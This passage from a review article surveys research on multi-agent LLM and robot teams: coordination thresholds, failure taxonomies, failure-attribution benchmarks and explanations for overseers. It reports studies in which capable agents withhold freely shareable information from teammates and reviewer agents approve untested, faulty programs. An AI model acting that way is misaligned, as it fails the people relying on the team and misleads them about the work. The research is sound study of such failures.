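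The full model explains a modest share, about 37%, of the variation in results that Kim and colleagues held back when fitting it (cross-validated R² = 0.373). With a different measure of capability, R² is 0.413. A simpler model using only capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add little. The full model is more useful for ranking arrangements. It correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the held-back configurations, compared with 54% for a model based on capability alone.

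The original preprint, from December 2025, made stronger claims. It covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, and its model had an R² of 0.513. The fit worsened when Kim and colleagues added bug-fixing and command-line tasks. The preprint also emphasized a penalty for teams on tasks with many tools, which the revised version treats as a tendency rather than a confirmed effect. Kim and colleagues presented their findings as scaling principles in the preprint, but in the journal version they call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

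### Why a threshold is hard to establish

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives three reasons for caution. The first is that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can improve by at most 10 percentage points, so gains shrink as the success rate approaches 100%, whatever the cause.

Single-agent success also depends on the benchmark and the model, which differ in many other ways. For example, single agents did almost equally well on financial research (34.9%) and command-line tasks (34.4%), both below the threshold, but centralised teams scored 28 points higher than single agents on financial research and nearly 7 points lower on command-line tasks. Whether the work could be divided seems to have mattered more than how well one agent did alone.

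The third reason is computation. Researchers can attribute a team's worse results to coordination only if the single agent had no more computation than the team, and better results only if it had no less.

A threshold could still arise from the way agents influence each other. Suppose that in each round of discussion, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents are right beforehand, the expected change is

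(1 − p)a − pb

which is negative whenever p is greater than a / (a + b). With a = 0.18 and b = 0.22, this threshold is 45%. Discussion would then raise a success rate of 30% by 6 points and lower one of 70% by 10. But Sajjadi Mohammadabadi stresses that the ratio of a to b in such an example is chosen to match the reported threshold. Nobody has measured these probabilities in Kim and colleagues' teams, and a search for a break in the data from the nine reviewed studies found none.

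Yang and Shi point out that plotting a team's gain against the single agent's score can mislead anyone trying to confirm the threshold. If the single agent was lucky, its score is too high, so the gain, which is the team's score minus the single agent's, is too low. Luck alone therefore makes teams seem less useful to strong agents. If 80% of the variation in the scores reflects real differences and 20% is luck, the plotted line has a slope of −0.2 even when a team's true gain doesn't depend on capability.

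### A test with simulated customers

Yang and Shi avoided this problem by measuring each model's capability on different tasks from those used to calculate the gain. They tested the threshold on τ²-bench, where an agent serves airline, retail or telecom customers under a written policy. Another language model played the customers, who also had to operate a device in the telecom tasks.

The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a second agent that used the company's database, and a third that advised on policy. Yang and Shi compared this team with a single agent over about 7,950 conversations, using six models. They let the whole team write at most four times as many tokens per conversation as a fairly long single-agent conversation used.

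The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed basic checks for malfunctions, and tied in the other. Single agents were clearly below 45% in only two combinations, so only these tested the prediction that a team would help. Using a team lowered the success rate from 34.0% to 12.0% in one and from 32.7% to 19.3% in the other. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit, the first team matched the single agent but typically used 5.5 times as many tokens. The second still trailed by 10 percentage points.

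The threshold correctly predicted 10 of the 12 results other than the draw, where the single agent's score was too close to 45% for a clear prediction. But a developer who always chose the single agent would have been right in all 12.

The test also shows how a badly connected team can fail. The orchestrator gave orders to the database agent without having seen the list of available tools. About 13% of its orders to change the database named a tool that didn't exist, and only a quarter went through exactly as written, well below the 90% standard Yang and Shi had set before the experiment. They later gave the orchestrator the list, which raised that share to 72% in a small trial, but they did not repeat the main experiment.

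The results therefore count against this team more than against teamwork in general. About three-quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. The policy adviser made no measurable difference to forbidden database changes, and the team more often failed to make a change that the customer needed. The customer model also mattered, since with a different one a team gained 10 points in the combination that had been a draw. Yang and Shi's estimate of how the gain varies with capability is too uncertain to show whether there is a threshold, but it does show that a success rate below 45% does not guarantee that a particular team will help.

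### Agents that withhold free help

A team of agents may fail because its members can't do the work or because they don't help each other. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a game to separate these two causes. Ten copies of a model hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks, each of which requires four pieces. A public directory shows who holds each piece. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like, and a sender keeps its own copy, so it loses nothing by helping. Every agent has instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

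The best strategy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. Agents that followed it completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Yadav and colleagues then ran three versions of the game with eight models. In the first, the agents did everything themselves. In the second, a program made all the requests, so the agents mainly had to send what others needed. In the third, a program answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work. The table shows results for six of the models, as a share of the best possible total.

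| Model | Agents do everything | Program makes requests | Program answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 agents could evidently do the work, because they reached 95% when a program supplied whatever they asked for, but they reached only 15% when they had to supply each other. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared readily but were poor at requesting pieces and submitting finished tasks.

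Yadav and colleagues conclude that several capable models withhold information although they gain nothing by it. The researchers examined 8,807 private notes that the agents wrote before acting and found explicit decisions not to share, but they acknowledge that such notes may be rationalisations rather than the real cause. The evidence that o3-mini withholds information is less clear than it appears in the table, because its agents answered 95% of requests when they made the requests themselves. The program requested every missing piece from every holder in every round, so o3-mini's agents may have struggled partly with the number of requests.

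More capable models didn't reliably cooperate better, but eight models are too few to show that capability makes no difference. The remedies depended on why a model failed to cooperate. Explicit instructions about what to request, send and submit roughly doubled the performance of models that had trouble with the work. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information. An agent like A in the renamed-field example might need such an incentive to send B the new name, even if B had asked for it.

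### Sharing evidence without using it

Agents also have to recognise which of their information the others need, and revise their own views when others share information with them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a task adapted from psychological research on group decisions. Five agents choose among four candidates, each rated on ten criteria. All the agents see the ratings on four criteria, which favour the wrong candidate. The ratings on the other six favour the right one, but each agent sees only two of these, so the team can find the right candidate only by combining what its members know.

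The agents used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. One agent with all ten ratings chose correctly 92.5% of the time. Five agents that each had part of the evidence and debated for three rounds were right only 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing. A majority vote among agents with partial evidence was right only 7.7% of the time, because most of them saw ratings that pointed to the wrong candidate.

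The transcripts show two problems. In 94% of cases, at least one agent left out some of the ratings it had been given privately. The agents were also too ready to agree. When all five favoured the wrong candidate, an agent changed its choice only 4.4% of the time, and the teammates' messages mostly reinforced the shared mistake. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced those messages with ones about a different case, agents changed their choice 63% of the time, and the team's success rate rose to 24.8%.

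This result comes from one small model on an artificial task, and stronger models may share evidence better. But it shows why splitting information among agents does not by itself make a team useful. Coding teams face a similar problem when each member knows about only part of a program. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that cooperating coding agents did much worse than one agent with the same total workload, and calls this a "curse of coordination".

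### Longer work and human overseers

Most of these experiments are short. Kim and colleagues' agents averaged between 7 and 44 turns per task, and Yadav and colleagues' game lasted 20 rounds. A team that works on a large program for days may have to revise its plan many times, replace agents that stop working, and keep track of promises made long before. An orchestrator that wastes effort on a three-turn crafting task could be worth using on such a project, or its mistakes could accumulate. Kim and colleagues note that their benchmarks do not cover long-running work or feedback from the real world. They also tested no more than nine agents at a time, so their results provide little evidence about teams of hundreds.

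Benchmarks can't easily score open-ended work, where part of the job is to decide what counts as a good result. A team might be valuable in such work because its members try different approaches, or it might waste effort because they pursue different goals. Success rates on bug fixes or financial questions can't show which is more likely.

No human overseer took part in any of these experiments, and even the customers in Yang and Shi's test were language models. In Kim and colleagues' study, centralised and decentralised teams had almost equal success rates, at 46.3% and 47.7% of tasks. These rates don't show whether the orchestrator's trace would make centralised teams easier for overseers to follow.

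## Studies of recorded runs: what goes wrong and whether the cause can be found

Success rates show that teams often fail, but finding out what went wrong in a particular run requires reading its trace. Researchers have used traces to classify failures and to look for the agent and step that caused each one.

### A catalogue of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a catalogue of failures called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Six experts began by reading 150 traces from five open-source frameworks for agent teams. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts labelled whatever they saw going wrong, without a list of expected failures, and compared the labels across frameworks. They stopped when further traces produced no new types of failure.

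Three annotators then tested whether different people would apply the types in the same way. They labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements, and rewrote, merged or dropped definitions. They did this three times, using 15 traces in all, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. It averaged 0.88 in the final rounds. The annotators had worked out the definitions together, so a newcomer might agree with them less often. On two frameworks not used to develop the catalogue, kappa was 0.79.

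Labelling many more traces by hand would have taken too long, so Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model do it. The model's labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. Chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement because most types of failure are absent from any given trace. The model missed 23% of the failures that people had marked, and people had not marked about 17% of the failures it reported. The final collection has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, of which 1,432 have labels only from the model.

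### Fourteen types

MAST has 14 types of failure in three categories. The shares below are of all the failures labelled, and one run can contain several.

| Category | Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Departing from the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
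| | Departing from an assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation without reason | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.9% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
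| | Checking only partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company, provides an example of a design failure. Asked for a word-guessing game with a new word each day, the agents wrote a program with a fixed word list, even when the request explicitly ruled that out. Cemri and colleagues blame the way the team turns requests into specifications.

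In one case of misalignment, an agent in charge of a phone service knew the required username format but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. In a case of failed verification, ChatDev's reviewers approved a chess program that compiled but had faults when it ran, because they had never tested it against the rules of chess.

The case of the renamed field would receive three labels, because agent A withheld the new name, B didn't ask whether the name had changed, and C checked the program incorrectly by using a practice database. An overseer with these labels would still have to work out how the failures combined.

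The category totals are a poor guide to how often coordination fails. The misalignment category includes two types of failure that can occur when an agent works alone: acting against its own reasoning and drifting from its task. Without them, the category's share falls from 32% to about 12%. The category may also miss some coordination failures, since some of the repeated steps may be agents redoing each other's work.

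Withholding information is the rarest type in the table, although Yadav and colleagues found that several capable models often fail to send what their teammates need. Withholding may be undercounted because the person or model labelling a trace has to notice that one agent had information another needed, even if neither mentioned it. The shares also don't show how far an error spread, which the error-amplification figures were meant to measure.

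### What a sample from 2025 can support

Cemri and colleagues chose popular frameworks whose traces they could read. They had to leave out Manus, a commercial agent product, because it doesn't release complete traces. Three frameworks (MetaGPT, ChatDev and AG2) supplied 83% of the traces, while three others supplied only 30 each.

Frameworks fail in different ways. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. A different mix of frameworks would therefore have changed the shares in the table. The models were also much weaker than today's. Most teams used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or smaller models, and the frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Neither these failure rates nor the table's shares can serve as estimates for teams in late 2026.

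The sample shows that each type of failure occurs, and it gives developers a common vocabulary for describing them. It also provides some evidence that how a team is organised affects its success even when the model stays the same. In ChatDev, one agent could end a discussion without the consent of the agent playing the chief executive. Giving the chief executive the final say raised task success by 9.4%, and adding a check of the finished program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't remove all 14 types of failure. Testing this would require repeating the labelling with current models.

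### Defining the step that caused a failure

A MAST label describes what kind of thing went wrong, but a developer also needs to know where to intervene. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use a formal definition of failure attribution from an earlier benchmark. A run τ is a sequence of steps, with exactly one agent acting at each step. Z(τ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For each step i, let τᵢ be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at that step. If Z(τᵢ) = 0, step i is a decisive error. A failed run can contain several decisive errors, so the definition selects the earliest:

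i* = min { i : Z(τᵢ) = 0 }

The agent that acted at step i* is the one responsible.

In the database example, the relevant steps are:

1. B looks up the field at 10:02 and finds `phone`.
2. A renames the field at 10:06 and tells nobody.
3. B finishes the program, assuming that the name is still `phone`.
4. C tests the program on a practice database with the old name, and it passes.

The run would have succeeded if A had announced the field's new name, if B had looked up the field again before finishing instead of assuming the name was unchanged, or if the agents had run a test on the real database. Under the definition, A is to blame because its silence came first, but this doesn't mean that A contributed more to the failure than B did. Choosing the earliest error is a convention that gives a benchmark one correct answer per run, whereas Shapley values would divide the blame.

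The answer also depends on what counts as a mistake. B's look-up at 10:02 was accurate, so it isn't a mistake under the definition. But if B should have waited for A, the look-up becomes the earliest error and B is at fault. If the orchestrator's plan counts as a step, its failure to specify an order is an even earlier error.

The definition also assumes that agents take turns, so it is harder to apply to teams that work in parallel. If the record doesn't show whether A's renaming or B's faulty line came first, the error that counts as the earliest could depend on how a program sorted the log.

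*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead traces a failure to the point at which it became inevitable, taking the agents' roles into account. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the team can still recover, so that agent is responsible if it misses the mistake. Under this rule, C would be responsible for the broken product because its job was to test the program.

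Even under the same instructions, people often disagree about which steps in a run were faulty. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently marked the faulty steps in 289 runs differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst expected the team to search the web first, while another thought it could reasonably start by writing code. The paper proposes ranking steps by how many experts marked them, so that developers can start with the faults everyone recognises. It also reports that language models, when asked several times, gave a range of answers that often matched different experts' views. It argues that benchmarks with one correct answer have made models seem worse at finding faulty steps than they are.

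### From partial traces to full ones

The first benchmark for failure attribution, Who&When, appeared in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, each with one agent and one step marked as responsible. A hand-built team produced 58 of the runs, which are up to 130 steps long, and automatically assembled teams produced the other 126, most of which are much shorter. The table gives the results Liao and colleagues report for both groups.

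| Method | Long runs: right agent | Long runs: right step | Short runs: right agent | Short runs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Language model reading the whole trace | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Liao and colleagues' method (October 2026) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

A language model that simply read the trace could often name the agent responsible for a failure, but it was hardly better than chance at finding the responsible step in long runs, and worse than chance in short ones. Naming the agent is easier because there are fewer agents than steps, but it is less useful to a developer, who may still have to search dozens of that agent's actions.

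Some of the difficulty came from the benchmark, because Who&When recorded what agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they had received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its runs, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause of the failure from the outputs alone. So they built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs that also includes each agent's inputs, its exchanges with tools, and the system's design. One of the three systems it covers is a single coding agent whose parts, such as the planner, are treated as separate components.

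An agent that could search the full traces named the right component 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and the information about the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. The missing material mattered more for the step because whether an action was wrong often depends on what the agent had been told. B's program, for example, looks like a mistake only if B had received the new name.

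TraceElephant also lets researchers change a suspected step and rerun the system. This raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step to 33.3%, but hardly changed accuracy in identifying the faulty component. A successful rerun does not prove that the suspected step caused the failure, because language-model agents vary between attempts and the team might have succeeded without the correction. For such teams, Z(τᵢ) is better understood as a probability than as a fixed 0 or 1.

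These results depend on the investigator knowing the right answer to the original task. Without that answer, and without re-running anything, accuracy fell to 59.1% for the component and 26.1% for the step.

### Tracing causes through a graph

Reading a long trace in order makes it easy to stop at a mistake that looks bad but did no harm. Two methods from autumn 2026 try to avoid this by first working out how the steps depend on each other.

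*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a causal graph. A language model first lists everything that looks slightly wrong. It then draws an arrow from one step to a later one if the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The model uses this graph to propose a decisive error.

The method then checks steps connected to the proposed one. The model writes a corrected version of the trace, and estimates how the run would have ended if only the first i steps had been corrected. S(i) measures how close that ending is to the right answer, so the benefit of correcting step i is

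ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

The search follows arrows forwards and backwards as long as it finds steps with a positive benefit. The model then chooses the decisive error from the steps found.

In one 15-step run, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a piece of code. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and an assistant invented a solution at step 12. Correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped, but according to Wang and colleagues' method, correcting step 12 would have helped most. When no single correction would save the run, as here, they choose the step whose correction would help most rather than automatically choosing the earliest error.

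Across six language models, the method found the right step in 44.8% of the short Who&When runs and 20.7% of the long ones, compared with 32.3% and 16.7% for the best competing method. Wang and colleagues supplied the right answers to the tasks and Liao and colleagues didn't, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

Liao and colleagues' method follows errors as they spread. It works as follows:

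1. Find the step where the failure became visible, usually the wrong final answer.
2. Draw a graph of which steps produced information and which steps used it.
3. Trace the graph backwards from the failure to find every step that fed into it.
4. Go through those steps in order, marking where an error entered, was passed on, changed or was corrected.
5. Search separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress.
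6. Choose up to four suspects and judge whether repairing each would have prevented the failure.

A language model makes the final judgement without re-running anything. Accuracy at identifying the faulty step in long runs fell from 32.8% to 1.7% without the search for spreading errors. Removing the search for loops did more damage in the short runs, where accuracy fell from 50% to 33.3%. On the long runs, the method beat its closest competitor by 3.45 percentage points, which is only two runs out of 58. Liao and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o and three newer open-weight models, which did worse than GPT-4o, so its performance with a current flagship model is unknown.

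Both methods could fail to trace the broken product to A's silence about the renamed field. Wang and colleagues' graph links a cause to an effect only if the cause was enough to produce it. A's silence was not enough, because B could have checked the name again, so the graph might omit the link. In Liao and colleagues' graph, the trail leads from the broken product to B's program and then to B's look-up, but it might never reach A, because A sent B nothing. Their method does check for omitted actions that the task required, but nobody had required A to report the change.

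### Learning from inserted errors

Experts are slow and expensive, so several newer benchmarks create failures whose cause is already known. *ReCast* (2026) describes how Who&When Pro was built by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping those that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the inserted error made the difference between success and failure. But each of these runs has one deliberate cause, whereas in the renamed-field case several ordinary actions combined to cause the failure.

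An inserted error may also be easier to recognise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows that programs that never compare one step with another can match or beat GPT-4.1 on such benchmarks. On AFTraj, which mixes inserted and natural failures, a program that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones. Such a program would be of little use in the case of the renamed field, where each action looks reasonable by itself.

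Methods that do well on one benchmark may do poorly on another. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a small model on 3,208 automatically labelled runs. On new runs from the same collection, it identified the agent responsible for the failure 81.0% of the time and the step responsible 63.3% of the time. On Who&When, without further training, those figures were 45.7% and 20.1%. The model was more useful as a source of hints for a larger model. Giving its predictions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised the larger model's accuracy at identifying the step in Who&When from 22.3% to 43.5%.

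### Coordination failures in trained teams

Teams that learn by trial and error may leave no messages or reasoning to read. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) uses the agents' value estimates instead. Each agent estimates the total reward that will follow from each of its possible actions. Agents trained on a shared reward should expect roughly the same total. If one expects 100 and another expects 20, they may be expecting different things to happen.

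For a state s, let Vᵢ(s) be the highest value that agent i gives to any of its actions. The disagreement in the team is

D(s) = Σ |Vᵢ(s) − Vⱼ(s)|

where the sum covers every pair of agents. The method, called DisQ, measures D at possible starting positions and tests only those where it exceeds a threshold. Gross and colleagues set the threshold so that about one position in ten would qualify.

Gross and colleagues tested a team whose members had trained separately on a game in which a "speaker" that can't move has to direct a "listener" to the right landmark. They counted a run as a failure if its reward was among the lowest 5% in random testing. They also used a genetic search, which varies the starting positions that led to the worst results.

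| How the starting positions were chosen | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| At random, filtered by DisQ | 4,310 | 491 | 11.4% |
| Genetic search | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Genetic search, filtered by DisQ | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

The filter doesn't always help. In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, it made no practical difference, because the starting positions hardly affected the outcome. In some partly trained teams, whose value estimates were still poor, it found fewer failures than random testing.

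A low reward also doesn't prove that the agents failed to coordinate, since one of them may have played badly. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for collisions, as a sign of poor coordination, in a game where two agents have to cover two landmarks. When the agents had trained separately, collisions occurred in 47.6% of failed runs and 21.7% of other runs. Coordination problems were thus more common in failed runs, but about half of the failed runs involved no collision.

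### During a run or afterwards

Most of these tools are for developers and auditors who investigate a run after it has failed. The definition of a decisive error refers to the final outcome, and Liao and colleagues' method works backwards from that outcome. Wang and colleagues' method also needs the right answer and takes about five minutes per run, compared with 15 seconds for a language model that reads the trace once. Five minutes is short for a developer looking for a bug but could be too long for an operator deciding whether to stop a team.

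The distinction is less sharp in a project that lasts for days. If a test fails on the first afternoon, part of the team could look for the cause while the rest keeps working. But the search would often identify the wrong step, and the benchmark scores don't measure whether suggestions that are right a third of the time save people effort or mislead them. People investigating a real incident also have no labelled answer to check a suggestion against.

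DisQ can warn developers before a run starts, and Gross and colleagues also examined whether it could warn them during one. In the game with two landmarks, they measured disagreement at every step of 5,000 runs by separately trained agents. Disagreement exceeded the threshold at some point in 81.8% of the 291 failed runs, usually after the start, but also in 37.6% of the successful runs. An operator who received one alarm for each of these runs would have had about 2,000 alarms, only about one in eight of them from a failed run. When the agents had trained with a shared network, alarms were almost equally common in failed and successful runs.

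DisQ also requires access to each agent's value estimates. Language-model agents don't ordinarily produce them, so an operator can't use DisQ in its current form to monitor these agents.

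## Explaining team behaviour to people: methods and user studies

Tools that search for a faulty step are useful mainly after a team has failed. When a team is working normally, its overseer has other questions, such as which agents do which tasks, in what order, and what they will do next. Researchers who study robot teams have developed ways to answer these questions, and some have tested the answers on people.

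*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) addresses teams that learned by trial and error and have no central controller. Such teams are hard to explain because each agent sees only its immediate surroundings and the team leaves no plan or messages to read. The paper's method needs only a record of what the agents did, so it works whether the agents trained together or separately.

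### Drawing the order of tasks

Suppose three robots search a damaged building. Each robot's log lists the tasks it completed, but the robots have no shared clock.

| Robot | Tasks completed, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | remove the obstacle, rescue the victim, fight the fire |
| 2 | remove the obstacle, fight the fire |
| 3 | check the stairs, fight the fire |

The method turns these logs into a Hasse diagram, a drawing of a partial order. Arrows lead from earlier tasks to later ones, and two tasks with no route between them have no known order. The algorithm builds the diagram as follows:

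1. It draws a starting point and adds robot 1's three tasks, with arrows from the start to the obstacle, from the obstacle to the victim, and from the victim to the fire.
2. Robot 2's log begins with the obstacle, which is already in the diagram. The algorithm adds robot 2's name to that task instead of drawing it again, because it assumes that robots sharing a task finish it at the same moment. It does the same for the fire, and draws an arrow from the obstacle to the fire.
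3. Robot 3's log contains a new task, checking the stairs. The algorithm adds it with an arrow from the start, adds robot 3's name to the fire, and draws an arrow from the stairs to the fire.
4. It deletes the arrow from the obstacle to the fire, because the route through the victim already shows that order.

Two routes to the fire remain, one from the start through the obstacle and the victim, and the other through the stairs. A reader can see that robots 1 and 2 removed the obstacle together and that all three fought the fire. Robot 3 checked the stairs before fighting the fire, but nobody can tell from the logs whether it did so before or after the rescue.

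Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct and complete. Correct means that on any route, each robot's tasks appear in the same order as in its log. Complete means that every robot's whole log appears on some route. For instance, the route through the victim contains all of robot 2's log, plus a rescue that robot 2 took no part in. The diagram therefore still contains every robot's log after the redundant arrow is deleted.

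These guarantees cover only the completed tasks in a single run, so waiting and failed attempts don't appear. An arrow shows only that one task came before another, which doesn't mean the second depended on the first. Robot 1 removed the obstacle before rescuing the victim, but the obstacle may not have been in the way. The algorithm also can't handle a robot that does the same task twice with another task in between. It would draw arrows in both directions between the two tasks, so the designer has to give each repetition its own name.

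Each diagram covers one run and is small, averaging 8 points and about 8 arrows for nine robots with seven tasks. A set of separate graphs, one for each robot, had 534 points and 525 arrows but covered 100 runs. The nine robots produced a different diagram in every run, so the diagrams for all 100 runs would have 800 points in total. One diagram is easy to read, but it may be a poor guide to what such a team will do in its next run.

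### Answers with "must" and "may"

To explain what a team tends to do, the method simulates many runs and draws a diagram for each. A user can then ask when agents do a task, why they don't do it in a certain situation, or what they do after it. If every run looked like the example, the answers would be roughly these:

| Question | Definite | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| When does robot 1 rescue the victim? | after removing the obstacle | after robot 3 checks the stairs |
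| Why doesn't robot 1 rescue the victim when only the obstacle is gone? | – | robot 3 hasn't checked the stairs |
| What do the robots do after removing the obstacle? | rescue the victim | check the stairs |

To answer the "when" question, the program finds the rescue in each diagram. Tasks on a route to the rescue came before it, tasks on a route from it came after it, and the order of all other tasks relative to the rescue is unknown. The program then lists which conditions held at each point in the diagrams and uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure, to find the shortest logical formula that separates the rescues from everything else. A template turns the formula into sentences.

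The program uses "may" for checking the stairs because the logs don't show whether the check came before the rescue. To avoid overlooking a real requirement, the program treats the check as having come first but marks the condition as uncertain. Checking the stairs could be essential to every rescue or irrelevant to all of them, so "may" doesn't mean "sometimes" here.

For a "why not" question, the program compares the user's situation with those in which the rescue happened and lists what is missing. For a "what next" question, it lists tasks as definite if the arrows lead directly to them, and as possible if they have no known order.

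The definite answers also need some caution, because "must" summarises what happened in the simulated runs. Something the robots always did in those runs therefore looks the same as something they were required to do. In answers to "what next", a task counts as definite if it came directly afterwards in any of the runs, even if only once in a hundred.

The answers can also become useless when agents work too independently. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained no definite conditions and 153 possible ones.

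### Testing the explanations on people

Participants in Boggess and colleagues' first study saw a table of which robots did which tasks and a list of rules about task order, covering the three most frequent plans in 100 runs. Both were derived from Hasse diagrams, which participants did not see. For comparison, participants also used side-by-side graphs, one for each robot, with that robot's most likely sequence of tasks highlighted. The 20 participants were recruited through university mailing lists, and their average age was 22 or 23. With each method, they answered six questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task had to come before another.

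Participants answered 4.25 questions correctly with the tables and rules, compared with 3.1 with the graphs. Of seven subjective ratings, the tables and rules scored higher only on completeness. The other six, including understanding and trust, did not differ significantly between the methods, even though participants knew how many answers they had got right before they gave the ratings. A survey of preferences alone would therefore have missed most of the benefit.

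Side-by-side graphs can mislead because each robot's most likely behaviour need not be part of the team's most likely behaviour. Suppose two robots divide their work in three ways:

| Share of runs | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | fights the fire | rescues the victim |
| 30% | rescues the victim | fights the fire |
| 30% | rescues the victim | checks the stairs |

Rescuing the victim is the most common action for both robot 1 (60% of runs) and robot 2 (40%). Someone who read the highlighted parts of both graphs would expect the robots to rescue the victim together, but they never do.

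The second study tested the answers to "when", "why not" and "what next" questions on 21 people with an average age of 24. They predicted what four robots would do, using either the new answers or answers that combined separate explanations of each robot. Their predictions were significantly better with the new answers for all three types of question, with very large effect sizes (above 2). Participants also rated the new answers higher on all seven scales, and the uncertain conditions did not slow them down.

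Part of this improvement came from the design of the test. One question asked participants to select every task that could follow a robot's check of the stairs, and the new explanation listed exactly those tasks just above the question. The older method never lists uncertain tasks, so participants who read its explanations lacked part of the answer. The study is good evidence that people can use information about which tasks may happen when an explanation includes it, but weaker evidence that they understand the team.

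Both studies used small samples of young people from universities, and the robots moved on simple grids. Participants answered prepared questions about prepared scenarios, but none had to watch a team at work and decide whether to step in.

### Teams with a central controller

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022), by the same researchers, addressed an easier problem. One policy chose all the agents' actions from a view of the whole situation, so the order of tasks was never in doubt.

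The 2022 method describes each situation by a few yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot has found the victim, and counts how often the team moves from one situation to another. For three robots, this gave a map of 63 situations and 577 transitions, far too many to show to a user, so the program searches for the most probable route from start to finish. The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities p of its steps, so giving each step a length of −log p makes the most probable route the shortest one, which standard software can find quickly. The result is a small chart with a row for each robot and a column for each moment at which the team completes a task.

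The researchers also found that explanations improved when the program filtered out agents and features that didn't matter for the task. Without the filter, its answer to "When does a flying robot rescue the victim?" included irrelevant conditions about whether a ground robot had detected the fire, and omitted that the rescue takes a flying robot and a ground robot together.

A study with 116 participants tested both ideas. The table also includes the 2026 study of task summaries.

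| Method | Compared with | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of the most probable run (2022) | Animation of the same run | 116 | 1.8 against 0.9 of 2 |
| Filtered answers (2022) | Unfiltered answers | 116 | 5.2 against 2.3 of 6 |
| Task tables and order rules (2026) | Side-by-side graphs | 20 | 4.25 against 3.1 of 6 |

Watching the team was less informative than reading a chart, although participants rated the two about equally on most scales. But the filter depends on someone telling the program which agents have to cooperate on which task. In the renamed-field example, nobody had noticed that A's task affected B's, so nobody could have told the program this.

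An overseer may also have their own plan. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) describes a method that explains why a user's proposed plan won't work. It lists every point where the plan would fail, whereas an earlier method stopped at the first.

### Plans that people can check by eye

The methods so far try to describe the team's behaviour well without changing it. *MAPS-X* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2020) changes the behaviour to make it easier to explain. It plans routes for several robots and is meant to let a human supervisor confirm, before the robots move, that none of them will collide.

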